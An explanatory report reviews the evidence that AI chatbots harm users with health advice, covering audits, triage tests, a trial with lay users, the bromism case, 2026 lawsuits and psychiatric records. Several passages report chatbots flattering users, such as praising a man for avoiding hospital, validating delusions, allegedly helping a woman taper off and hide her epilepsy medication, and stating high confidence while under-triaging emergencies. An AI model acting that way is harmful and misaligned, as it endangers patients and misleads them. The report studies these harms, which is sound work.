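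The questions also varied in how much harm a bad answer could do. Hedrih (2026) lists some of them in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. Someone who got a bad answer to "Is it safe to get a stem cell therapy for Parkinson's disease?" could lose a lot of money and perhaps damage her health, but a bad answer to "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" is unlikely to hurt anybody.

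The audit's mix of questions may have led it to understate how often lay users get highly problematic answers. Of the 49 such answers, 40 came from open-ended questions, which invite a list or an explanation, and nine came from closed questions, which often had one correct answer. Lay users probably ask a lot of open-ended questions.

The tested models are now outdated. Hedrih lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and GPT-3.5, the last of which was already more than two years old when the researchers tested it. One published figure also looks wrong. According to BMJ Group's release, 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, which would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that quality did not differ significantly between chatbots, so the 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers.

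Error rates are lower for ordinary questions and newer models. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that reviewers graded 150 answers per model to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. They found 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74.0% of Grok 4.1's. Major safety errors were much rarer than unacceptable answers, at 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% respectively.

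An answer can be inaccurate without being dangerous. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury from ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice.

The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* quotes Tiller as saying that the advice in his audit would "more than likely cause somebody harm if they were to follow" it. He may well be right, but his audit has no data on how many people would follow the advice.

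### Tests of urgency

For someone deciding whether to go to hospital, the most important part of an answer is how urgent it makes the problem sound. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency, soon after OpenAI launched it in January. They wrote 60 case descriptions and ran each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels.

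ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), meaning it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It over-triaged 64.8% of the non-urgent cases, mostly by recommending a scheduled doctor's visit, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

All 64 emergency responses came from four case descriptions, which covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate test of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. Pooling the two tests would cut the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the rate for emergencies in general, which depends on the mix of emergencies that real users have.

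The test was better at exposing erratic behaviour, because doing so doesn't require a representative sample. In one description, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a suicide helpline banner in all 16 versions of this case. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to the risk of suicide, the banner disappeared from all 16.

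OpenAI objected that people do not use ChatGPT Health this way. A spokesperson said it is designed for follow-up questions rather than a single response (Advisory Board, 2026). The researchers' prompt also required the recommendation to be a single letter, which ruled out conditional advice such as "go now if your blood sugar is above this number".

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that format does matter, using the same four emergencies. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models reply in ordinary prose, the rate was 50%. When they kept the new wording but required a single-letter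 answer, it was 21%.

The prose answers were less alarming than they seem from the 50% figure. The graders scored every failed answer as "within 24 to 48 hours", but the advice was generally to be seen the same day. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the patient was told to check her glucose and ketones and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case needed an emergency department. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the difference between formats may come partly from a real change in their advice and partly from how the graders scored it.

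The safety of "go if your readings are high" depends on a sick and possibly confused person taking the readings. A doctor who reads the transcript may judge the advice sound, but can't tell whether it worked without knowing what happened to the patient over the next few hours.

Users also get little warning when an answer is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots had to state their confidence with each recommendation. Their stated confidence was high 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency.

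### What lay users do with a good model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the links that an audit leaves out. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults online and asked them to imagine themselves in medical situations at home. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain.

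The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

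| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under half, but with 1.76 times the odds of model users | no significant difference from model users |

The models named a relevant condition almost every time, but the people using them did so about a third of the time, significantly less often than people who used other sources. The groups did about equally well at choosing a level of care, which matters more for safety, but most people in every group chose the wrong one.

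Bean and colleagues say on their project page that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement than chatbots. Their results support this for naming conditions, but for deciding where to seek care, they show only that these chatbots made no detectable difference.

### Where the information was lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged across the three models, compared with about 95% when the models read the whole scenario. Much of the drop came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out important information. One participant with gallstones did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16 conversations.

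A larger loss occurred between the conversation and the final answer. The right condition came up in 69% of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants had to choose among them without medical training. The conditions they listed were correct 38.7% of the time, barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

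Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario received opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but the chatbot told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes Bean as saying, "Very, very small words make very big differences." But the second participant's words included the detail a doctor would most want to know, that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o did not ask the first participant how the headache began, although a doctor would have.

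This largely explains how a model can do well alone while its users do not. Alone, the model reads a complete description written by doctors. A lay user has to know which details matter, and learning that is a large part of medical training. Models also perform much worse when they have less information. According to ScienceAlert, a study of 21 models in JAMA Network Open found that they failed to list the right set of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time when they had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. With examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%.

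Lay users may also be unable to tell which answers are good. In an experiment for *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. The group was very small and mostly young, but Bean and colleagues found something similar in a much larger group. Their participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done no better than the controls.

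Bean and colleagues tried replacing the human participants with GPT-4o playing the patients, which would save researchers a good deal of money if it worked. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

### The pretend-patient objection

Nobody in that trial was ill. Reiter excludes such studies from his evidence on real-world harm because real patients care more about the answer and bring their own knowledge and preconceptions. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25. Someone who really has a frightening headache might ask many more questions than a paid volunteer, and she can answer questions about her own body that the scenario doesn't cover.

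Pretending could also make the task easier, because participants had a clear written account of their symptoms, while a real patient has to put a vague pain into words. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise argue that tests with tidy case descriptions overstate how well the chatbot performs.

The objection casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison between groups. The control group was pretending too, so low effort alone doesn't explain why chatbot users did worse at naming conditions. Low effort could still have affected the chatbot groups more, because holding a conversation takes more effort than reading an NHS page.

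The trial's age is a bigger problem. It took place in 2024, and OpenAI, for one, has since replaced GPT-4o with models that score much better on medical questions. A newer model might also ask about the sudden onset even if the user didn't mention it. The control condition is out of date too. Few people saw AI summaries above their search results in 2024, but a control group told to use a search engine today would read a lot of AI-written advice.

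### Newer trials

Google has run much larger studies with people's own health problems. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI systems that assess symptoms. Some were designed to ask follow-up questions, and one let the user lead the conversation. Clinicians then judged the systems' lists of possible diagnoses. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that ran from November 2025 to May 2026, in which patients preparing for a medical appointment used either a structured AI agent or a chatbot with minimal instructions.

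These studies largely avoid the pretend-patient objection, and they are suited to finding out which AI system works best. But every participant used AI, so neither trial can show whether the AI left people better or worse off than their usual sources would have. The patients preparing for appointments were also about to see a clinician, who could correct any mistake.

A Chinese trial includes the missing comparison. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Participants assessed written cases with help from either a search engine or DeepSeek, according to Veeva's page of the same title. The design resembles that of Bean and colleagues, but with nearly five times as many people.

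*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, describes a trial, still recruiting in 2026, that compares a standard chatbot with a structured one. The structured version is meant to address the failures that Bean and colleagues found by helping people who leave out symptoms or misinterpret the advice. If it works, changing how the chatbot conducts the conversation could make it safer without changing the underlying model.

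### The argument over net harm

Many warnings about chatbots depend on an argument like this:

1. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health.
2. Some of the answers are dangerously wrong.
3. Some of the people who receive those answers act on them.
4. Some of the people who act end up worse off than they otherwise would have.
5. At this scale, even low rates add up to a great many injured people.

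Nobody seriously disputes the number of users or that some answers are dangerous, and surveys suggest that millions of people act on what they read. The evidence is weak on how often acting on a wrong answer leads to a worse outcome, because none of these audits and trials measured it.

Multiplying an error rate by the number of users does not show how many people are harmed. In the audit of breathing and lung questions, 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers contained a major safety error. Applying that rate to the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week gives about 10 million people a week who get a dangerous answer. But this treats every health question, including questions about diet, as if it were about the lungs. Even if the figure were right, it would count hazards, and in the invented example above only one hazard in 250 became a harm.

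Still, the conclusion is probably true. With this many users, the rates would have to be extremely low for the number of injured people to be small. But the argument leaves out the people whom chatbots help.

Defenders of chatbots also start from how many people use them. They point out that many users cannot reach or afford a doctor when they need advice, and would otherwise rely on guesswork, a relative or social media. If a chatbot's advice is usually better than those sources, people who follow it will usually make better decisions, and chatbots could prevent more harm than they cause.

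In the invented example, suppose the chatbot persuades 20,000 of the same million people to see a doctor when they would have stayed at home, and 2% of them avoid a worse outcome as a result. The chatbot then harms 200 people and prevents a worse outcome for 400. If it persuades only 5,000, it prevents a worse outcome for 100 and does more harm than good. An audit of dangerous answers would produce the same result in both cases, because the dangerous answers are the same.

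The defence is also incomplete. Some users lack a doctor, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health seem to get medical care as well, so their alternative was often a good one. Advice that looks better when assessed by itself also did not lead to better decisions in the trial by Bean and colleagues, where a control group using only ordinary sources such as search engines did at least as well. People may make better decisions with newer models, but higher scores on medical questions would not prove it, because the trial's 2024 models already scored well on their own.

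Even the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health do not think people should abandon AI health tools, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health, told Advisory Board that before companies release such tools to make life-affecting decisions, they should test them in a controlled trial to make sure the benefits outweigh the harms.

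To settle the question, a trial would need to recruit people with new symptoms of their own and randomly offer some of them a current chatbot, while the others used whatever they normally would. Researchers would follow both groups for weeks or months, count late diagnoses, hospital admissions, deaths and needless visits, and report results separately for people with and without a regular doctor. The case for net benefit would be much weaker if chatbots failed to help even people without a regular doctor. If chatbots helped that group and did not harm other people on average, there would be much less reason to infer worse outcomes from wrong answers.

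A chatbot could injure some people even if the average outcome were favourable. If 1% of people in each group had a serious outcome, the chatbot might have had no effect on anyone, or it might have harmed some people and saved an equal number of others. Finding the injured people would require investigating individual cases.

The trial would also have to be very large. Suppose that 1,000 people in every million would have a serious outcome anyway, and that the chatbot adds the 200 per million from the invented example. Researchers would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to keep the control group from using ChatGPT or reading the AI summaries in search results.

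A trial that recruited only people at high risk could be smaller. If 5% of people with a certain kind of chest pain had a serious outcome without the chatbot and 6% had one with it, about 8,100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A hospital network could run a trial of that size, though the result would not apply to other symptoms, such as a swollen calf.

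## Single cases: what one injured user can show

A doctor writing a case report starts with one injured patient and works backwards to the cause. Doctors usually publish these reports because something about the patient surprised them and they want colleagues to recognise similar cases.

Case reports can reveal a kind of harm that nobody expected. Researchers who audit a chatbot have to guess which questions might get a dangerous answer, and few would have thought to ask what can replace the chloride in table salt.

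A case report can't show how often the harm happens. Nobody knows how many other people have asked ChatGPT about replacing chloride, or how many kept using salt after reading the answer. Doctors also tend to publish rare cases. A man who reached hospital late because a chatbot told him he had heartburn would look like any other heart attack patient who arrived late, so his doctor would probably not publish his case even if there were thousands like him.

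### The man who gave up chloride

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but his chloride reading was 126 mmol/L, far above the normal limit of 108, and his anion gap was −21.

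The anion gap is a routine check on the balance of charged particles in the blood. Doctors calculate it by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, which in his case gave 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. The result is nearly always positive, so a large negative number suggests that one of the measurements is wrong. His chloride reading was wrong because the hospital's test gives falsely high results when the blood contains a lot of bromide. After consulting poison specialists, the doctors concluded that he most likely had bromism, or bromide poisoning. A separate test measured his bromide at 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper reference limit of 7.3 mg/L.

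Bromism was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter sedatives contained bromide, and it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. It became rare after the FDA eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989.

During his first day in hospital the man became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape. The doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him intravenous fluids and risperidone, an antipsychotic. As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and had been surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

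He spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors tapered off the risperidone before he went home, and he was still well without it two weeks later.

The doctors who treated the man with bromism never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they suspected the answer was about other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide, with a note that context matters but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

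Because the doctors published their question, anyone can now ask each new model the same question to see whether the hazard persists, though this can't reveal what this man read.

### Did bromide cause the illness?

*Causality assessment* is a structured judgement of how likely it is that a product caused a particular adverse event. Drug safety staff make these judgements routinely, and two methods are widely used.

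The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre publish the WHO-UMC system, which sorts suspected links between a drug and an event into six categories. A link is "certain" if the timing fits, no disease or other drug could explain the event, the patient improves after stopping the drug, and the event is a specific, recognisable effect of it. Re-exposure should confirm the link if necessary. A link is "probable" if other causes are unlikely and the patient improves after stopping, and "possible" if the timing fits but something else could also explain the event. It is "unlikely" if the timing fits poorly and other explanations are plausible. Assessors use "conditional" when they need more data, and "unassessable" when the information is inadequate and nobody can add to it.

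The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten scored questions. An unknown answer scores zero. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | Bromide and the man's illness | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
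| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | Other people who acted on similar advice |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 / −1 | Yes: +2 | Whether the answer came before the decision |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | None |
| Did the event return on re-exposure? | +2 / −1 | Not tried: 0 | None |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 / +2 | Arguable: −1 to +2 | Whether the person would have done it anyway |
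| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Not tried: 0 | None |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | The conversation log |
| Did severity change with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Not known: 0 | None |
| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 / 0 | Not known: 0 | Whether the person had acted on AI advice before |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | Yes: +1 | Proof of the action, such as a receipt |

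The total is between 5 and 8, and every score in that range counts as "probable". The remaining doubt is about other possible causes. The man's very restrictive diet had left him short of vitamin B12, and a severe shortage can cause psychosis on its own, but it would not explain the bromide in his blood. The risperidone may have helped him recover, but he stayed well after he stopped taking it. Giving him more bromide could have tested whether it was the cause, but no responsible doctor would have done so.

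### Did ChatGPT cause the bromide use?

The man said he consulted ChatGPT before he took the bromide, so its advice could have led him to take it. But he already wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He had looked elsewhere and found only advice about sodium, which suggests that ChatGPT gave him the idea of using bromide. However, bromine is directly below chlorine in the periodic table, and a man determined to run this experiment might have got the idea from a chemistry book.

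On the Naranjo scale, this step scores 2 points for timing and between −1 and 2 for other causes, for a total of 1 to 4, or "possible". A WHO-UMC assessor might also choose "possible", or might call the link "unassessable" because nobody can recover the conversation. Even if ChatGPT's answer was about cleaning and he misapplied it, the advice harmed him if he would not otherwise have taken bromide.

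Four of the ten questions have no real equivalent for a single piece of advice. The man could stop taking bromide but couldn't unread the answer. Showing it to him again would prove nothing, because he now knows what bromide does. There is no placebo version of the answer, and advice has no agreed dose. When his doctors put the question to ChatGPT themselves, they were testing the product, as a laboratory might test another pill from the same packet. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot's answers vary with the wording and with earlier messages.

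Without those four questions, a case about advice could score at most 8 of the scale's 13 points, so it could never be rated "definite". A scale designed for advice would have to rely more on what the person intended beforehand, what the chatbot told them and what they then did, and most of that evidence is in the conversation.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Some people who believe that ChatGPT injured them or their relatives have sued OpenAI, and their complaints contain far more detail than a typical case report. The details below are the plaintiffs' allegations.

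Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, filed suit in San Francisco on 22 July. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his account of several months of conversations with GPT-4o. On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell and asked ChatGPT about it. Four days later he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop, and emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. When he said that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

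He told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July, he called an ambulance, and the hospital found large blood clots in both lungs.

Winters claims that ChatGPT's advice kept him immobile, and his doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he wasn't moving. But he also says he felt faint whenever he moved around his home, so he might have spent those weeks in the recliner anyway. His doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, the disease may have begun before ChatGPT told him to rest.

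His stronger claim is that ChatGPT delayed his care. If he already had small clots in June, a doctor who found them could have started treatment weeks before the large ones nearly killed him. But a doctor might not have found them, since the emergency staff had seen nothing alarming. Winters also felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms for years, which might have kept him away even without ChatGPT. On the other hand, he had a wife who is a registered nurse and a congregation urging him to get help. On this evidence, ChatGPT may well have delayed his care, but it is harder to say whether earlier care would have prevented the embolism.

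OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. This statement describes the product's purpose and does not establish whether the chatbot's advice injured the man.

The parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI in the same city on 27 October. Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say that she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026) and that ChatGPT helped her hide this from her doctors (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026).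 The family's law firm says the medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Such deaths occur in roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medicine as prescribed, so the cause of death alone doesn't prove that the taper killed her. But uncontrolled seizures are a major risk factor, and stopping an effective drug makes them more likely. If the parents are right about the doses, the link between the taper and her death is plausible. It is still unclear whether Wan would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. In a Rock Health survey, 18% of AI health users said they had changed their medicines after consulting a chatbot, but a survey can't show which of them had already decided to.

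Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI in October under the state's consumer fraud law. According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), Bird accuses the company of failing to give proper warnings or restrict the use of ChatGPT, particularly by minors, amid reports that it gives false medical advice and encourages violence or self-harm. Seven other states have sued or announced plans to. At a press conference, Bird objected to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that people should tolerate some harm in return for AI's benefits.

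The Iowa case can draw attention to a pattern, but it doesn't add a new injury to a count. Bird's petition cites lawsuits that families had already brought, so counting the petition and those lawsuits as separate cases would count the same people twice.

Counting the lawsuits also requires deciding what counts as medical advice. Winters' suit was reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice (The Next Web, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*). But ten weeks earlier, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, had sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose. They allege that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) described this as medical advice, though others might class it as advice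 on recreational drugs. OpenAI responded that Nelson had used an earlier version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Withdrawing that version may protect later users, but it doesn't change whether the version harmed Nelson.

### What the conversation logs reveal

The bromide patient's doctors had to guess what ChatGPT had told him, whereas Winters' lawyers could quote ChatGPT's words, with dates. A chat log shows what the user asked, which symptoms he left out and whether the chatbot told him to see a doctor. It may also show whether he had already made up his mind.

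Logs can reveal changes that a single-question test would miss. When Winters asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such disclaimers became rarer the more he used it. By March 2025, ChatGPT was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements. Nelson's family describe a similar change. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes dated screenshots in which ChatGPT first refuses to advise him and later offers two programmes for resetting his tolerance to kratom. An auditor who asked either man's last question in a new conversation might have got a cautious answer.

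The published extracts are still only those that Winters' lawyers chose to support his case. The lawyers refer to several hundred messages of inaccurate advice but quote a small fraction of the whole record. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, OpenAI can look for messages in which ChatGPT urged Winters to get help. If the parties settle first, the public may never see the rest of the record, and no court will have decided what caused the injury.

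Even a complete log leaves out what happened away from the screen. It might contain a tapering schedule, but an investigator would need pharmacy records or leftover pills to show that the user followed it. Lawsuits are also a poor sample of injuries. To sue, a bereaved family has to get into the dead person's account, suspect the chatbot and find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing. A patient who lost two days to bad advice and then recovered is unlikely to sue.

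### 185 reports of delusions and other harm

Some injuries develop over months of conversation and don't depend on any one answer. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user. They noted that it is unclear whether chatbots can bring on psychosis in people who were well, or whether they worsen an existing illness.

The largest set of cases in this section comes from the Human Line Project, a Montreal-based support group for people affected by AI chatbots. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the group used a form on its website to collect accounts from users who described harm to their own mental health, and from relatives, partners or friends who described harm to someone else. It removed identifying details and passed the accounts to researchers at King's College London. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan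 and colleagues (2026) discarded 52 of the 237 responses because they were empty, duplicated or lacked enough detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience decided whether each account clearly described items such as a delusion, a hospital admission or a job loss. A third rater settled disagreements, and the counts include only items rated as clearly present. The two raters agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is only moderate agreement, which isn't surprising because the raters had short written accounts and could not question anyone.

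| Rated as clearly present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 46 | 56 | 102 (55.1%) |
| Social isolation | 29 | 76 | 105 (56.8%) |
| Relationship breakdown | 18 | 43 | 61 (33.0%) |
| Hospital admission | 19 | 20 | 39 (21.1%) |
| Job loss | 13 | 18 | 31 (16.8%) |

In 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of accounts, which may just reflect how many people use it. Advice was a stated reason for using the chatbot in only 28 of the 185 accounts, so they are mostly evidence about a different danger than wrong answers about salt or chest pain.

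These percentages describe the people who filled in the form and cannot be applied to chatbot users in general. To take part, someone had to believe that a chatbot had done harm, find the support group and want to tell it what had happened. People who were too ill to see a problem could appear only if somebody else wrote in. This may partly explain why loss of insight (not recognising one's own illness) appeared in 60% of second-hand accounts but only 22% of first-hand ones. Relatives may also have written mainly about the most severe cases.

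The form could have influenced the results, because it included direct questions for relatives about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had described the AI as conscious or alive. Isolation was the most common outcome, and belief in a conscious AI was the most common theme among the delusions. The form had no question for relatives about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure of 32% with a previous psychiatric diagnosis is probably too low. Among people who wrote about themselves, it was 55%. An earlier illness is an obvious alternative cause, though it could also make a person more vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with everything.

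Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues noted that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The update may have contributed to the harm, but the researchers accept that the timing may only reflect growing use. The form also opened that August, and people are more likely to report recent events.

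The study's researchers have potential interests on both sides. One runs the Human Line Project, though the King's researchers did the coding and analysis independently, and two have received OpenAI funding for other research. They describe their findings as preliminary evidence of a *signal*, a pattern in reports or data that suggests a new or changed risk and should be investigated. That description is fair, because severe harm recurs across the accounts often enough to justify a search of psychiatric records, which would not depend on who chose to write in.

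Two of the Naranjo questions that make no sense for a single answer do apply to months of conversation. An investigator can ask whether the delusions faded when the person stopped using the chatbot, and whether they returned when the person started again. The form for relatives included neither question.

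## Health records and population studies: finding harm that nobody reports

Hospitals hold records on millions of people who will never report harm from a chatbot or sue over it. A psychiatrist who notes that a patient has stopped sleeping and talks to ChatGPT all night may have recorded a harm, even if neither of them would think to report it. Researchers can search for such notes, ask every patient who arrives at a hospital the same question, or follow a group of users to see what happens to them.

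### Psychiatric notes in Denmark

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients of psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. The notes ran from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* lists "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" among the search terms, and according to PsyPost the researchers also caught misspellings such as "chatboot", "ChatGBT" and "ChatJPT".

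The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently read the notes for signs that a chatbot had contributed to a patient's symptoms, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients, and others included suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

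A delusion about ChatGPT may be the reason for an appointment, so it goes into the notes, but a comforting chat with it probably doesn't. The counts of 38 and 32 therefore don't show that harm and benefit are nearly balanced.

Notes that mentioned possible harm became clearly more frequent over the period. More patients may have been using chatbots, or the chatbots may have become more dangerous to them. Østergaard, who leads the group, suspects that the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", but he also thinks that part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of the technology. Counting harmless mentions as well would help test that explanation. If notes about recipes and homework had tripled while notes about harm had risen sixfold, general awareness of chatbots would be a poor explanation for the difference, though staff might still have become more alert to harm in particular.

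### Why 38 in 54,000 is not a rate of harm

Reiter, who thinks health providers are probably the best source of representative data on chatbot harm, reports the Danish result as less than 0.1% of the patients who used the service (38 of 54,000, or 0.07%). But the *denominator*, the count of users or uses that the number of harms is divided by to get a rate, should include only people who used a chatbot, and this one includes everyone the service treated. The 38 include only patients whose harm came up in a consultation, went into the notes and matched a search term.

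Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use them for mental health, but these come from general surveys and samples of chatbot users, and there are hardly any estimates for patients. Clinicians probably miss much of their patients' chatbot use. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, found that 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

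If half of the Danish patients used chatbots and clinicians recorded every case of harm, 0.14% of users were harmed. If a quarter used them and clinicians recorded only one case in ten, 2.8% of users were harmed, a rate twenty times as high. Researchers could narrow this range by interviewing a random sample of patients to estimate how many used chatbots and how often their notes left out a harm they described.

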